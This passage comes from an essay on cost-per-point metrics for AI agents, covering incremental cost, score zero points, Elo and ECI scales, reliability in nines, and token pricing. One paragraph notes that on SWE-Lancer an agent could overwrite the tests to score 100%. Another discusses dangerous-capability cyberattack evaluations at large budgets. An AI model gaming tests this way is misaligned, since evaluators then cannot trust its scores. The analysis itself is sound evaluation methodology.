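The cost of further points rises faster in the test-generation study. Codex with GPT-6 Luna cost $0.039 per attempt and wrote adequate tests for 28.3% of the requirements. Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost four times as much, $0.158, and reached 34.4%. Each additional adequate test therefore cost about $1.95, compared with an average of $0.15 for Luna. Qi and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 8.8 points for the 6.1-point gain, which puts the cost of an additional test between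 about $1.35 and $4.25.

Spending more than that improved the score very little. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 reached 35.9% at $0.68 per attempt. At face value, each additional adequate test cost about $35, but the gain is too small to be sure it is real. GPT-6 Sol cost the most, at $1.16 per attempt, and did worse than DeepSeek. If a developer needs $10 worth of time to write each missing test, DeepSeek in Claude Code is the best of these choices, even though Luna has by far the lowest cost per success.

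For other work, the most expensive agent may be the best choice. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tests agents that diagnose the causes of computer system failures. Codex diagnosed 68.9% of cases correctly with Luna, for less than one cent per case; 85.6% with Flash, for about five cents; and 88.9% with Sol at a very high reasoning setting, for about 26 cents.

Moving from Luna to Flash costs about $0.25 per additional correct diagnosis, and moving from Flash to Sol costs about $6.40. Most outages cost a business far more than $6.40, so an operator would have good reason to choose Sol even though its cost per point is more than 20 times Luna's. The exception is when the 277 seconds Sol takes per case is too long.

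Further points can also cost less than the average. In the study of securities filings described earlier, the version of FilingLoop that updates its own guidance cost $139 more than the fixed version. Zhang and colleagues calculate that each additional requirement it met cost $0.62. The fixed version averaged $1.61 per requirement, so the self-updating version's average was lower, at $1.48. In general, cost per point falls when the extra points cost less than the current average and rises when they cost more.

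An incremental figure is useful only if it compares against the right alternative. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) rates long-term memory systems for agents by their extra success per extra dollar, relative to an agent without memory. This can show whether a memory system is better than none, but a buyer choosing between two memory systems needs to know how their cost and success differ from each other.

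Such figures can also be unstable when the differences are tiny. One system cost $0.00066 per episode with memory and $0.00046 without it. Its rating fell from about 17,300 to 4,839 when a language model replaced a free text-matching rule in one step.

### The spending curve

Each configuration above has one cost and one score, but a buyer can often pay for the same agent to work longer. The agent's spending curve, s(x), gives its score for each budget x. If the curve starts at zero and each extra dollar adds fewer points than the last, cost per point is lowest at the smallest budget.

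To prove this, take a small budget x and a larger budget y, and draw a straight line from the origin to the curve at y. Because the curve bends downwards, it can't fall below this line between the two ends. The height of the line at x is (x/y) × s(y). Therefore

s(x) ≥ (x/y) × s(y), which rearranges to x/s(x) ≤ y/s(y).

The left side of the second inequality is the cost per point at the small budget, and the right side is the cost per point at the large one. They are equal only if the curve is straight all the way from zero to y.

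Take an agent with the curve s(x) = 100x/(x + 10):

| Budget | Score | Cost per point | Cost of the next point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 9.1 | $0.11 | $0.12 |
| $10 | 50 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| $40 | 80 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| $90 | 90 | $1.00 | $10.00 |

Cost per point falls towards $0.10 as the budget and the score shrink towards zero, so someone who wanted the lowest cost per point would stop the agent almost as soon as it started. A buyer who values a point at $2.50 should spend $40, because each further point up to that budget costs less than $2.50.

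Real runs often have a start-up cost, because the agent may have to read a large codebase or install software before it can score. If this costs F dollars, cost per point becomes (F + x)/s(x). It is high for very small runs, which spread the start-up cost over few points, and lowest when the next point costs as much as the average.

In the example, this happens when spending after start-up is √(10F). With a start-up cost of $2.50, the optimum is $5, which gives a score of 33. With a start-up cost of $10, it is $10, which gives a score of 50, and with $40, it is $20, which gives a score of 67.

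The best budget for a buyer who values a point at $2.50 is still $40 after start-up in all three cases, because the start-up cost is the same however long the run lasts. That cost affects only whether the run is worth starting. The budget with the lowest cost per point, by contrast, depends on the agent's overheads and not on what a point is worth.

If short runs have the lowest cost per point, splitting a budget among many of them might be best. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long run with ten short runs that together had the same number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the ten short runs together averaged 60.6% and the long run 41.7%.

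On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, the scores differed only slightly, 70.1% to 67.3%, and only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens. Below that, the short runs ended before they got far enough. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

### The highest score an agent can reach

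An agent that scores 80 for $40 and one that scores 20 for $10 both cost $0.50 per point, even if the second could never score higher on any budget. The ratio doesn't show the highest score an agent can reach or the budget it needs to get there.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much evaluations miss by stopping early. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. When a record grew long, the harness replaced its older parts with a summary. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

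| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 tasks. With the usual budget, the models score nearly as high as this harness allows on HealthBench, but well below that on Humanity's Last Exam. The newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. Their token savings were less regular. A metric based on cost could therefore miss much of the improvement from one generation of models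 to the next.

These omissions are most serious in tests of dangerous capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed two sets of cyberattack tests the institute had run earlier. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. On a 32-step attack on a simulated network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

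Suppose one agent completes the first 16 steps of such an attack for $50 and always gets stuck there, while another completes all 32 for $5,000. On a 100-point scale, the first costs $1 per point and the second $50. But only the second can carry out the attack, and $5,000 is little money for a criminal group, let alone a government. Someone who needs the attack to work only once can accept many expensive failures first. An evaluator who compared the agents by cost per point would rate the less dangerous one 50 times better.

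A low price still affects the danger, because far more people can afford an attack that costs $5 than one that costs $5,000. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets show what well-funded groups could achieve, and results at low budgets what people with few resources could. They recommend that evaluators report performance over a range of budgets and compare generations of models at matched budgets within that range.

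### When the average is the right price

Average cost is still useful to a buyer with little money and a large supply of interchangeable tasks. Suppose a company has $100 and thousands of equally useful tasks like those on the benchmark. It could run agent A on 25 batches of 100 tasks and get 1,000 successes. For the same money, it would get about 500 successes from B and 200 from C. A's points add up here because each run works on new tasks.

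In vaccine economics, *How to Get Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Right?* makes a similar exception, accepting the average ratio when the only choice is between one vaccine and nothing. Doing nothing has zero cost and zero effect, so the average and incremental ratios are equal.

A long job made of many small steps can come close to this case. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) has a model answer each step several times and takes a vote. The paper recommends choosing the model with the lowest c/p, where c is the cost of a call and p is the chance that it is right. This ratio is the cost per success for a single step.

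The ratio c/p works best when p is high. The paper's more detailed formula divides by 2p − 1, because wrong votes cancel right ones. A model that costs $1 per thousand calls and is right 60% of the time has a lower c/p than one that costs $2 and is right 90% of the time. But dividing by 2p − 1 gives $5 for the first model and $2.50 for the second. The less accurate model also needs a larger lead in each vote.

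If the company has only ten batches of tasks, however, running A on all of them costs $40 and completes 400 tasks, which leaves $60 unspent. Using B instead of A on a batch costs another $10 and completes 30 more tasks. The company can therefore run B on six batches and A on four, completing 580 tasks for $100.

Health economists recommend this rule for a fixed budget. *Some reflections on the use of inappropriate comparators in CEA* describes a health system that ranks its options by incremental cost and funds them in order until the money runs out. The last option it funds shows what one more unit of health is worth under that budget. For the company, the equivalent figure is $0.33 per point, the cost of moving a batch from A to B.

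*Mutually Exclusive Interventions in the Cost-Effectiveness Bookshelf* (Siverskog and Henriksson, 2020) gives an example in which average cost isn't enough to choose between treatments. A health system has three groups of patients, and each patient can receive only one of several treatments. Four of the 11 treatments have the same average cost, $25 per year of life in full health. For three of them, each extra year costs $29, $50 and $100 compared with the next cheaper option worth considering, and extended dominance rules out the fourth. With a budget of $700,000 for 3,000 patients, the system can afford only the one at $29 per extra year.

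## How the score's zero point and units change the ranking

Under cost per point, an agent that scores 80 counts as having delivered twice as much as one that scores 40. That is right only if a score of zero means the agent delivered nothing. On many benchmarks an agent can earn points without doing anything useful, and some scales have a zero that their makers picked for convenience. Moving the zero can change which agent has the lowest cost per point.

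In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished ratio scales from interval scales. On a ratio scale, such as length, time or money, zero means none of the quantity, so one value can be twice another. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, only the differences between values are meaningful. A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as one at 10°C, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit.

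Dividing cost by a benchmark score requires the score to have a meaningful zero and meaningful distances between values. Benchmark scores often come with no guarantee of either. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often choose a metric because it puts models in the right order, without requiring the distances between scores to mean anything in particular.

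### Multiplying and adding

If an evaluator multiplies every score by a positive constant k, cost per point becomes

C/(kS) = (1/k) × C/S

Changing the scale of the scores from 0–1 to 0–100 divides every system's cost per point by 100, so the ranking stays the same.

Adding a constant is different. Take two configurations, of which the second costs more and scores higher. If the evaluator adds b to both scores, the cheaper one has the lower cost per point when C₁/(S₁ + b) < C₂/(S₂ + b). As long as both new scores are positive, this rearranges to

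b > (C₁S₂ − C₂S₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

The right-hand side is a fixed number, so a large enough b always puts the cheaper configuration ahead. Each pair of configurations with different costs has its own threshold, and once b exceeds all of them, the ranking depends only on cost.

Subtracting a floor f from each score has the opposite effect and favours the higher scorer. For agents A (40 points for $4) and B (70 points for $14), the order reverses when f exceeds (14 × 40 − 4 × 70)/(14 − 4) = 28. On a graph of score against cost, the line through A and B meets the score axis at 28.

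| Change to every score | A | B | C | Lowest cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.50 | A |
| subtract 30 | $0.40 | $0.35 | $0.80 | B |
| subtract 38 | $2.00 | $0.44 | $0.95 | B |
| subtract 65 | – | $2.80 | $2.67 | C |
| add 1,000 | $0.0038 | $0.0131 | $0.0370 | A |

Any of the three agents can rank first, depending on the floor. In the last row, C's cost per point is 9.6 times A's, close to the tenfold difference in their costs, so the scores have little effect on the comparison.

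A configuration that is both cheaper and better than another stays ahead of it when the zero point moves, as long as both scores remain positive. The incremental cost per point also stays the same, because the shift cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Moving from A to B costs $0.33 per extra point, and a buyer can compare that price with the value of a point without knowing where zero is.

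### Points for guessing or doing nothing

An obvious floor for a multiple-choice test is the average score from random guessing. The tests in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* include one with four options per question and one with ten, so their floors are 25% and 10%. If A, B and C had taken a test with four options, A would cost $0.27 per point above the floor and B $0.31, so A would keep only a small lead. With three options, the floor would be 33.3% and B would rank first, at $0.38 against A's $0.60.

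The usual correction for guessing subtracts the chance score g from the score S and rescales the remainder to a 100-point scale, giving 100 × (S − g)/(100 − g). Only the subtraction affects the ranking. The correction assumes that an agent either knows the answer or guesses at random, which doesn't quite hold for an agent that can rule out some options.

Agents can also score by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up a checklist for such flaws and applied it to ten popular benchmarks, including τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and on these the grader passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged. These tasks made up 38% of the airline section and 6% of the retail section. An agent that returned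 empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

The agent that does nothing scores 38 on the airline tasks, and its empty responses cost almost nothing, so it has by far the lowest cost per point. Subtracting 38 from every score would reduce its score to zero but leave the GPT-4o agent with −3 points. Cost per point doesn't work for negative scores, because among agents with the same negative score, the one that spent the most has the lowest ratio.

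Subtracting a floor isn't really the right fix for the airline score, because the same score can come from very different results. An agent that passes 50% of the tasks may have handled every impossible request correctly and only about 19% of the rest, or failed every impossible request and passed about 81% of the others. The benchmark's makers would have to change how they grade the impossible tasks, for example by requiring the agent to explain its refusal. Some flaws leave no floor to subtract. On SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without solving a task.

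A maximum achievable score below 100% distorts the ranking less than a minimum score above zero. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. If those tasks were no harder or easier than the rest, the breakage multiplied every agent's expected score on the browser tasks by about 0.72. This raised every agent's cost per point by the same factor, so it didn't change their order.

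Benchmark designers can avoid giving points for inaction. In its version of AutomationBench, Artificial Analysis separates objectives, which the agent must achieve, from guardrails, which hold at the start and which the agent must not break. Breaking a guardrail reduces the task's score to zero, but respecting all of them earns nothing by itself, so an agent that does nothing scores zero.

Even when every point represents real work, easy tasks can raise all the scores by the same amount. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 physics problems, and seven leading models solved 30 of them on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis leaves those 30 out of its main index and uses the other 40. Suppose two models solve all 30 easy problems, and one also solves 10 hard ones for a total of $10, while the other solves 20 for $15. The first model costs less per solved problem when the easy ones count ($0.25 against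 $0.30), but dividing the same totals by only the hard problems solved makes the second cheaper ($0.75 against $1.00).

| | Cheaper model | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all 70 problems | 57.1% | 71.4% |
| Cost per point | $0.175 | $0.210 |
| Score on the 40 hard problems | 25% | 50% |
| Cost per point | $0.40 | $0.30 |

The work and the spending are the same in both comparisons. The easy problems belong in the score only if the buyer needs them solved and would otherwise have to pay for that. If every candidate can solve them, they don't help the buyer choose between candidates, but cost per point still includes the points for solving them.

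### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which originated in chess, come from comparisons between pairs of competitors. Some leaderboards use them for AI models by having people or other models judge which of two responses is better. In the usual version, a competitor rated R₁ beats one rated R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding 500 to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore can't determine where zero is, and someone has to choose it. Artificial Analysis does so by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 1600 in GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, and GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000 in AA-Briefcase.

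The blog dodiesworld lists the median rating and median price of several companies' models and warns against ranking them by rating divided by price. The last two columns below show why.

| Company | Median rating | Median price per million tokens | Price per 1,000 rating points | Price per point above 1,450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1474 | $1.13 | $0.77 | $0.05 |
| OpenAI | 1466 | $5.00 | $3.41 | $0.31 |
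| Anthropic | 1496 | $10.00 | $6.68 | $0.22 |

The ratings differ by 2% and the prices by a factor of nine, so dividing price by rating ranks the companies by price. Subtracting 1,450 from every rating doesn't change any predicted result, but it moves Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in this ranking. Neither ratio shows that a model rated 30 points higher should win about 54% of comparisons.

An Elo rating is the logarithm of a quantity called Bradley–Terry strength, as Fogelson and colleagues explain. Strength does have a natural zero, because a competitor with zero strength never wins. If two competitors have strengths of 3 and 1, the stronger one wins three times out of four. Adding a constant to the Elo ratings multiplies all the strengths by the same factor, so the ranking by cost per unit of strength doesn't change. That ranking is still useful only to a buyer who would pay three times as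 much to triple the odds of winning.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Composite indices combine many benchmarks into one number. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Its formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

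Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. As with Elo, only the difference between C and D matters, so Epoch has to choose a zero point. It first makes the benchmark difficulties add up to zero, then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, used a different normalisation. The public index uses this one to make the numbers easier to interpret.

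Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves, the scale is arbitrary, and the two reference values may change. It describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. ECI is therefore meant as an interval scale, on which scores can be meaningfully subtracted but not divided.

Dividing cost by ECI also gives the scores almost no influence on the ranking. Six leading models from 2025 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* range from 146.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 150 for GPT-5. The highest score is 2.4% above the lowest, so whenever two of these models differ in cost by more than 2.5%, the cheaper one has the lower cost per ECI point. If Epoch had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 20, the index's predictions would be the same, but the six scores would range from 16.42 to 20, a difference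 of 22%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have an infinite cost per point.

Epoch's figures show how much the choice of denominator matters. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the ECI scale but different slopes. Suppose a model with an ECI of 140 costs $10 to run on either benchmark, and a model with an ECI of 150 costs $20.

| Score in the denominator | Model at ECI 140, $10 | Model at ECI 150, $20 | Cost per point |
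|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 140 | 150 | $0.07 and $0.13 |
| WeirdML | 39% | 59% | $0.26 and $0.34 |
| ARC-AGI | 25% | 72% | $0.40 and $0.28 |

The cheaper model costs less per point on ECI and WeirdML, but the more expensive one does on ARC-AGI, even though the models and their costs are the same in each comparison. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate, and it has a true zero. When Epoch launched ECI, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. On that basis, the more expensive model can handle tasks four times as long for twice the money.

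### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of them measure a share of tasks or answers, so their zeros are fairly natural, but one contributes an Elo rating. Version 5.0.1 converts this AA-Briefcase rating into a score of (Elo − 500)/2000, limits it to between 0 and 1, and gives it 15% of the weight. Starting the range at 500 is a choice, and starting it at 0 with the same width would add 3.75 index points to every model rated between 500 and 2000.

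An extra 3.75 points would reduce cost per point by about 13% for Mistral Large 4, which *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) lists at 26.0, but by only 7% for a model with 52 points. Another 5% of the index is one minus the hallucination rate on a set of factual questions. A model that declined to answer anything would have a hallucination rate of zero, which should earn it 5 points.

The size of a point also differs between scales. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, set a threshold of 12 points on ECI and matched percentiles to find the equivalents on two other scales, which were 94.7 points of Elo and 5.0 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The size of a point doesn't affect the ranking within one scale, but a cost per ECI point can't be compared with a cost per Intelligence Index point. Costs per point on different versions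 of an index can't be compared either. Raschka keeps the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 apart because the set of evaluations changed.

### Testing a published ranking

A forum post, *AI Intelligence and Benchmarking Cost (Feb 2026)* (2026), divided an older version of the Artificial Analysis index by the cost of running its benchmarks. The poster used AI tools to produce the analysis, and three of the seven costs are estimates from token counts, so this section uses the figures only to test the method. The fourth column inverts the post's ratio to give dollars per index point.

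| Model | Index score | Benchmark cost | Cost per point | Cost per point above 26.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | $70.64 | $1.68 | $4.56 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42 | $124.58 | $2.97 | $8.04 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | $384.00 | $7.68 | $16.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | $1,179.00 | $24.56 | $54.84 |
| Grok 4 | 41 | $1,568.34 | $38.25 | $108.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | $2,304.00 | $45.18 | $94.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | $2,486.45 | $46.91 | $93.83 |

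Ranking the models by cost per point gives the same order as ranking them by cost. The post also gives an "adjusted score" meant to penalise models for falling short of the leader. The stated formula is quadratic, but the published values equal 2S − 53, where S is the original score, which doubles each model's distance from the top score. This is the same as 2 × (S − 26.5), and doubling doesn't affect the ranking, so the adjustment has the same effect as subtracting 26.5 from every score. By cost per adjusted point, Grok 4 drops from fifth place to last, and Claude Opus 4.6 moves narrowly ahead of GPT-5.2.

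DeepSeek's first place is much more secure. It stays first with any floor up to about 40.2, two points below its own score. Above that floor, GLM-5 overtakes it. Checking a range of floors shows which parts of a ranking depend on the zero point.

A percentage of an index score also depends on where the zero is set. In *Model release exhaustion*, a blog post, the investor Tunguz describes six popular models as delivering about 77% of the frontier's performance at 2.5% of the cost of Claude Fable 5. If a model with half the frontier's score were useless to a buyer, the zero would move up to that score, and the six would deliver only 54% of the useful performance. They would still be about 22 times cheaper per useful point, so the case for them on cost doesn't depend much on the zero.

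Some claims about value don't depend on where the score's zero is set. The software developer Willison suggested that DeepSeek V4 Flash might offer the best "value-per-intelligence" of any model, with an index score of 50 at about $0.028 per task. Models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much, and a model that scores lower and costs more ranks behind it wherever the zero is set. The zero matters only in comparisons with models that score higher. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* avoids the problem by plotting its index and cost per task on separate axes, so moving the zero shifts every agent up or down by the same distance.

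### When points are not worth the same

Points on a scale can differ in value even if the scale has a meaningful zero. A four-point gain in an agent's success rate cuts its failures from five in 100 to one if the agent starts at 95%, but only from 60 to 56 if it starts at 40%.

One way to reflect the difference is to count the "number of nines" of reliability, as Fogelson and colleagues discuss. METR gives the formula as −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Going from 95% to 99% adds 0.70 nines, but going from 40% to 44% adds only 0.03.

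The three example agents stay in the same order when the score is counted in nines. A has 0.22 nines at $18 per nine, B has 0.52 at $27 and C has 0.70 at $57. A's cost per nine is a third lower than B's, whereas its cost per point was half of B's. Counting nines always shifts the comparison towards the higher scorer, because each extra point adds more nines at higher scores.

Among reliable agents, the shift is large enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose agent E succeeds 90% of the time and costs $10 per run of the benchmark, and agent F succeeds 99% of the time and costs $18.

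| Measure | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per point | $0.11 | $0.18 |
| Cost per nine | $10.00 | $9.00 |
| Cost per step in a chain | $1.52 | $0.26 |

The last row applies to a job with many steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the longest job with a 50% chance of success has log(0.5)/log(p) steps, which is about 6.6 for E and 69 for F. Fogelson and colleagues use this relationship to explain why time horizons grow so much faster than success rates.

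The right scale depends on how the agent is used. A software engineer who checks the agent's code at regular intervals and wants it to be right each time has little left to gain once the success rate is near 100%, so the ordinary score may be a reasonable measure. An engineer who wants the agent to work on longer and longer tasks keeps benefiting as errors become rarer, and should look instead at how many steps in a row the agent can complete without an error.

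Nines aren't always a better unit than percentage points. If each failure costs a company $50 to fix, four fewer failures per 100 tasks save $200, whether the success rate rises from 40% to 44% or from 95% to 99%. Nines suit cases in which each tenfold cut in errors is worth about the same, or in which an agent has to reach a certain level of reliability before anyone will trust it to work alone. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* argues that high-stakes autonomous work needs three to five nines.

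Measuring that many nines takes many tests. By the formula, an agent that passes all 100 tasks on a benchmark has infinitely many nines, and therefore a cost per nine of zero at any price, while one that passes 99 has two nines. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* used an evaluation size of a million to compare models on variations of a mathematics question. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.0614%. Their success rates differ by less than 0.04 percentage points, so cost per point would in effect compare only their prices, even though Qwen2.5-Math-7B fails about 2.4 times as often.

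### A constant added to the cost

Small constants can matter on the other side of the ratio too. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiVA*, present a system of agents that rewrites its own instructions and the connections between its members. They rate it with a cost-efficiency score of

100 × P / (C + 0.01)

where P is performance between 0 and 1, C is cost, and higher is better. The 0.01 prevents division by zero. The paper's appendix introduces C as seconds of inference time and then, just below the formula, describes it as the total inference cost in dollars. The main text also uses dollars.

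Because the score adds a constant to the cost, the choice of unit can change which agent ranks first. Suppose one agent succeeds on 20% of tasks at $0.002 each and another on 30% at $0.004 each. Without the constant, they score 10,000 and 7,500 points per dollar, and the cheaper agent leads in any unit. Adding 0.01 to the cost in dollars changes the scores to 1,667 and 2,143, so the more accurate agent leads. Adding 0.01 to the cost in cents (0.2 and 0.4) gives 95 and 73, so the cheaper agent leads again.

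The constant of 0.01 added to the cost probably didn't affect the published comparison. On GAIA, HiVA had an average score of 5.5, compared with 5.2 for MaAS, a rival system. HiVA's accuracy averaged about 20.5% across the three difficulty levels, which implies a cost of about 3.7. Adding 0.01 to that changes the score by only 0.3%. But the unit of cost is unclear. The appendix gives the cost of the full optimisation process as about $0.10 per GAIA question, and entering $0.10 in the formula would give a score near 190.

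Adding a constant to every agent's cost generally has the opposite effect of adding one to every score. As the constant grows, differences in spending matter less, until the ranking is by score alone. Agent A loses its lead over B once both cost about $9.34 more.

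## What is counted as cost

A published cost per point usually includes only the model's tokens, but users may also have to pay for software, computers, failed attempts and people to check the work. Some of these cost far more than the tokens, and leaving one out favours the configurations that use the most of it.

### New input, cached input and output

Most of what an agent reads is text it has read before, and providers charge much less for rereading text they have stored in a cache. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists the prices of Claude Opus 4.7 per million tokens: $5 for new input, $6.25 to cache text for five minutes or $10 to cache it for an hour, $0.50 to reread it from the cache, and $25 for output. Rereading 500,000 tokens from the cache costs $0.25 instead of $2.50 at the full input price.

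Charging the full price for all input tokens overstates the cost of agents that take many steps, which makes agents with short runs look better. Counting only output tokens has the opposite effect, because it leaves out the cost of rereading input at each step.

*ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports both output tokens and dollars, and the two measures give conflicting results. The agents receive a finished circuit and have to draw its layout, the pattern of shapes on each layer of the chip, using professional design software. A layout scores zero if it breaks the manufacturing rules, doesn't match the circuit or fails in simulation. Otherwise, its score out of 100 depends on electrical performance and area. Each part of the score has a cap, so exceeding the target in one part can't make up for a weakness in another.

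The team ran 22 configurations of seven models on 21 public and 19 private tasks. Average scores ranged from 4.22 to 80.26 on the public tasks and from 1.43 to 67.01 on the private ones. More reasoning effort didn't always help, as GPT-6 Astra scored 80.26 on the public tasks at medium effort and 77.23 at high effort. The paper's token-to-score ratio divides total output tokens by total score. On the private tasks, two models at high effort had almost the same score:

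| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 66.92 | 67.01 |
| Output tokens per point | 1,464 | 2,157 |
| Model cost per task | $28.19 | $7.19 |
| Cost per point, using cost per task | $0.42 | $0.11 |

Astra wrote a third fewer tokens per point than Sol but cost nearly four times as much because its token prices are higher. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists Astra at $10 per million tokens for new input, $50 for output and $1 for cached input, and Sol at $2, $10 and $0.10. At these prices, Astra's roughly 98,000 output tokens per task cost about $4.90, and Sol's 145,000 cost about $1.45.

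For these two models, at high effort on private tasks and medium effort on public ones, cached input made up 57.8% to 73.0% of model cost and output only 17.4% to 27.2%. At Woolf's prices, those shares imply that Astra read 16 to 21 million tokens from cache per private task and Sol 42 to 52 million. Sol used more cached input and output tokens than Astra but still cost less, because its price per cached token was a tenth of Astra's. At Astra's prices, Sol's runs would have cost around $60 per task.

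Woolf puts cached reads at 96% to 99% of token spending in coding agents, and infers that cutting their price by 75% lowers the total cost by 70% to 75%. The circuit results suggest a smaller saving. Cached input was probably about 98% of Sol's tokens but at most 73% of the cost, so cutting its price by 75% would have lowered the total cost by 43% to 55%.

A task's cost also depends on how much text has built up before it starts. Arena, which ranks agents on work from real users, found that later tasks in a session cost more because the model processes everything that came before. Users stay longer with models they like, so averaging over whole sessions would make those models look expensive. Arena therefore counts at most the first three tasks of each session. This makes the comparison fairer, but it understates the cost for someone who works in one long session.

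### The date of the price list

On 30 July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Luna's price fell from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens, according to Quartz (2026). The price of the larger GPT-5.6 Sol stayed the same.

Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reported the three models' scores on its Intelligence Index and their approximate costs relative to Sol. The table sets Sol's cost per task at 100 and applies the price cuts to the other two models.

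| Model | Score | Cost on 9 July | Cost per point | Cost from 30 July | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 59 | 100 | 1.69 | 100 | 1.69 |
| Terra | 55 | 50 | 0.91 | 40 | 0.73 |
| Luna | 51 | 20 | 0.39 | 4 | 0.08 |

Sol cost about four times as much per point as Luna before the price cut and about 22 times as much afterwards, although neither model had changed. The order of these three stayed the same, but Woolf notes that without the cut Luna would have compared worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. An 80% price cut for Astra would also reverse the circuit result, because the same layouts and scores would then cost $5.64 per task, below Sol's $7.19.

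Some price changes help one kind of agent more than another. In August, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol by 20% for input and by a third for output, so the saving was larger for agents that write a lot. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a promotional price, available at least until 21 November. Anthropic kept input and output prices for Fable 5.1 the same as for its predecessor but charged 75% less for cached input, which saved the most for agents with long histories.

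The price can also depend on the time of day and the speed of the service. DeepSeek (2026) introduced peak and off-peak prices in August, with off-peak tokens at half the peak price, so an evaluator could halve an agent's cost per point by running the benchmark off-peak. OpenAI's Fast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, which reduces time per point but raises cost per point.

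*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as a new data point when its price changes. For a set of graduate-level science questions, it uses 138 price points for 93 models. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten per year among the models with the best combinations of price and score. Epoch AI had earlier used prices per token to estimate that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to newer models' use of more tokens, which a price per token doesn't reflect.

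As prices change, costs calculated from a frozen price list, like the one AstaBench uses, stop matching what a buyer would pay today. The gap is largest for the models whose prices have fallen most.

### Subscriptions and private hardware

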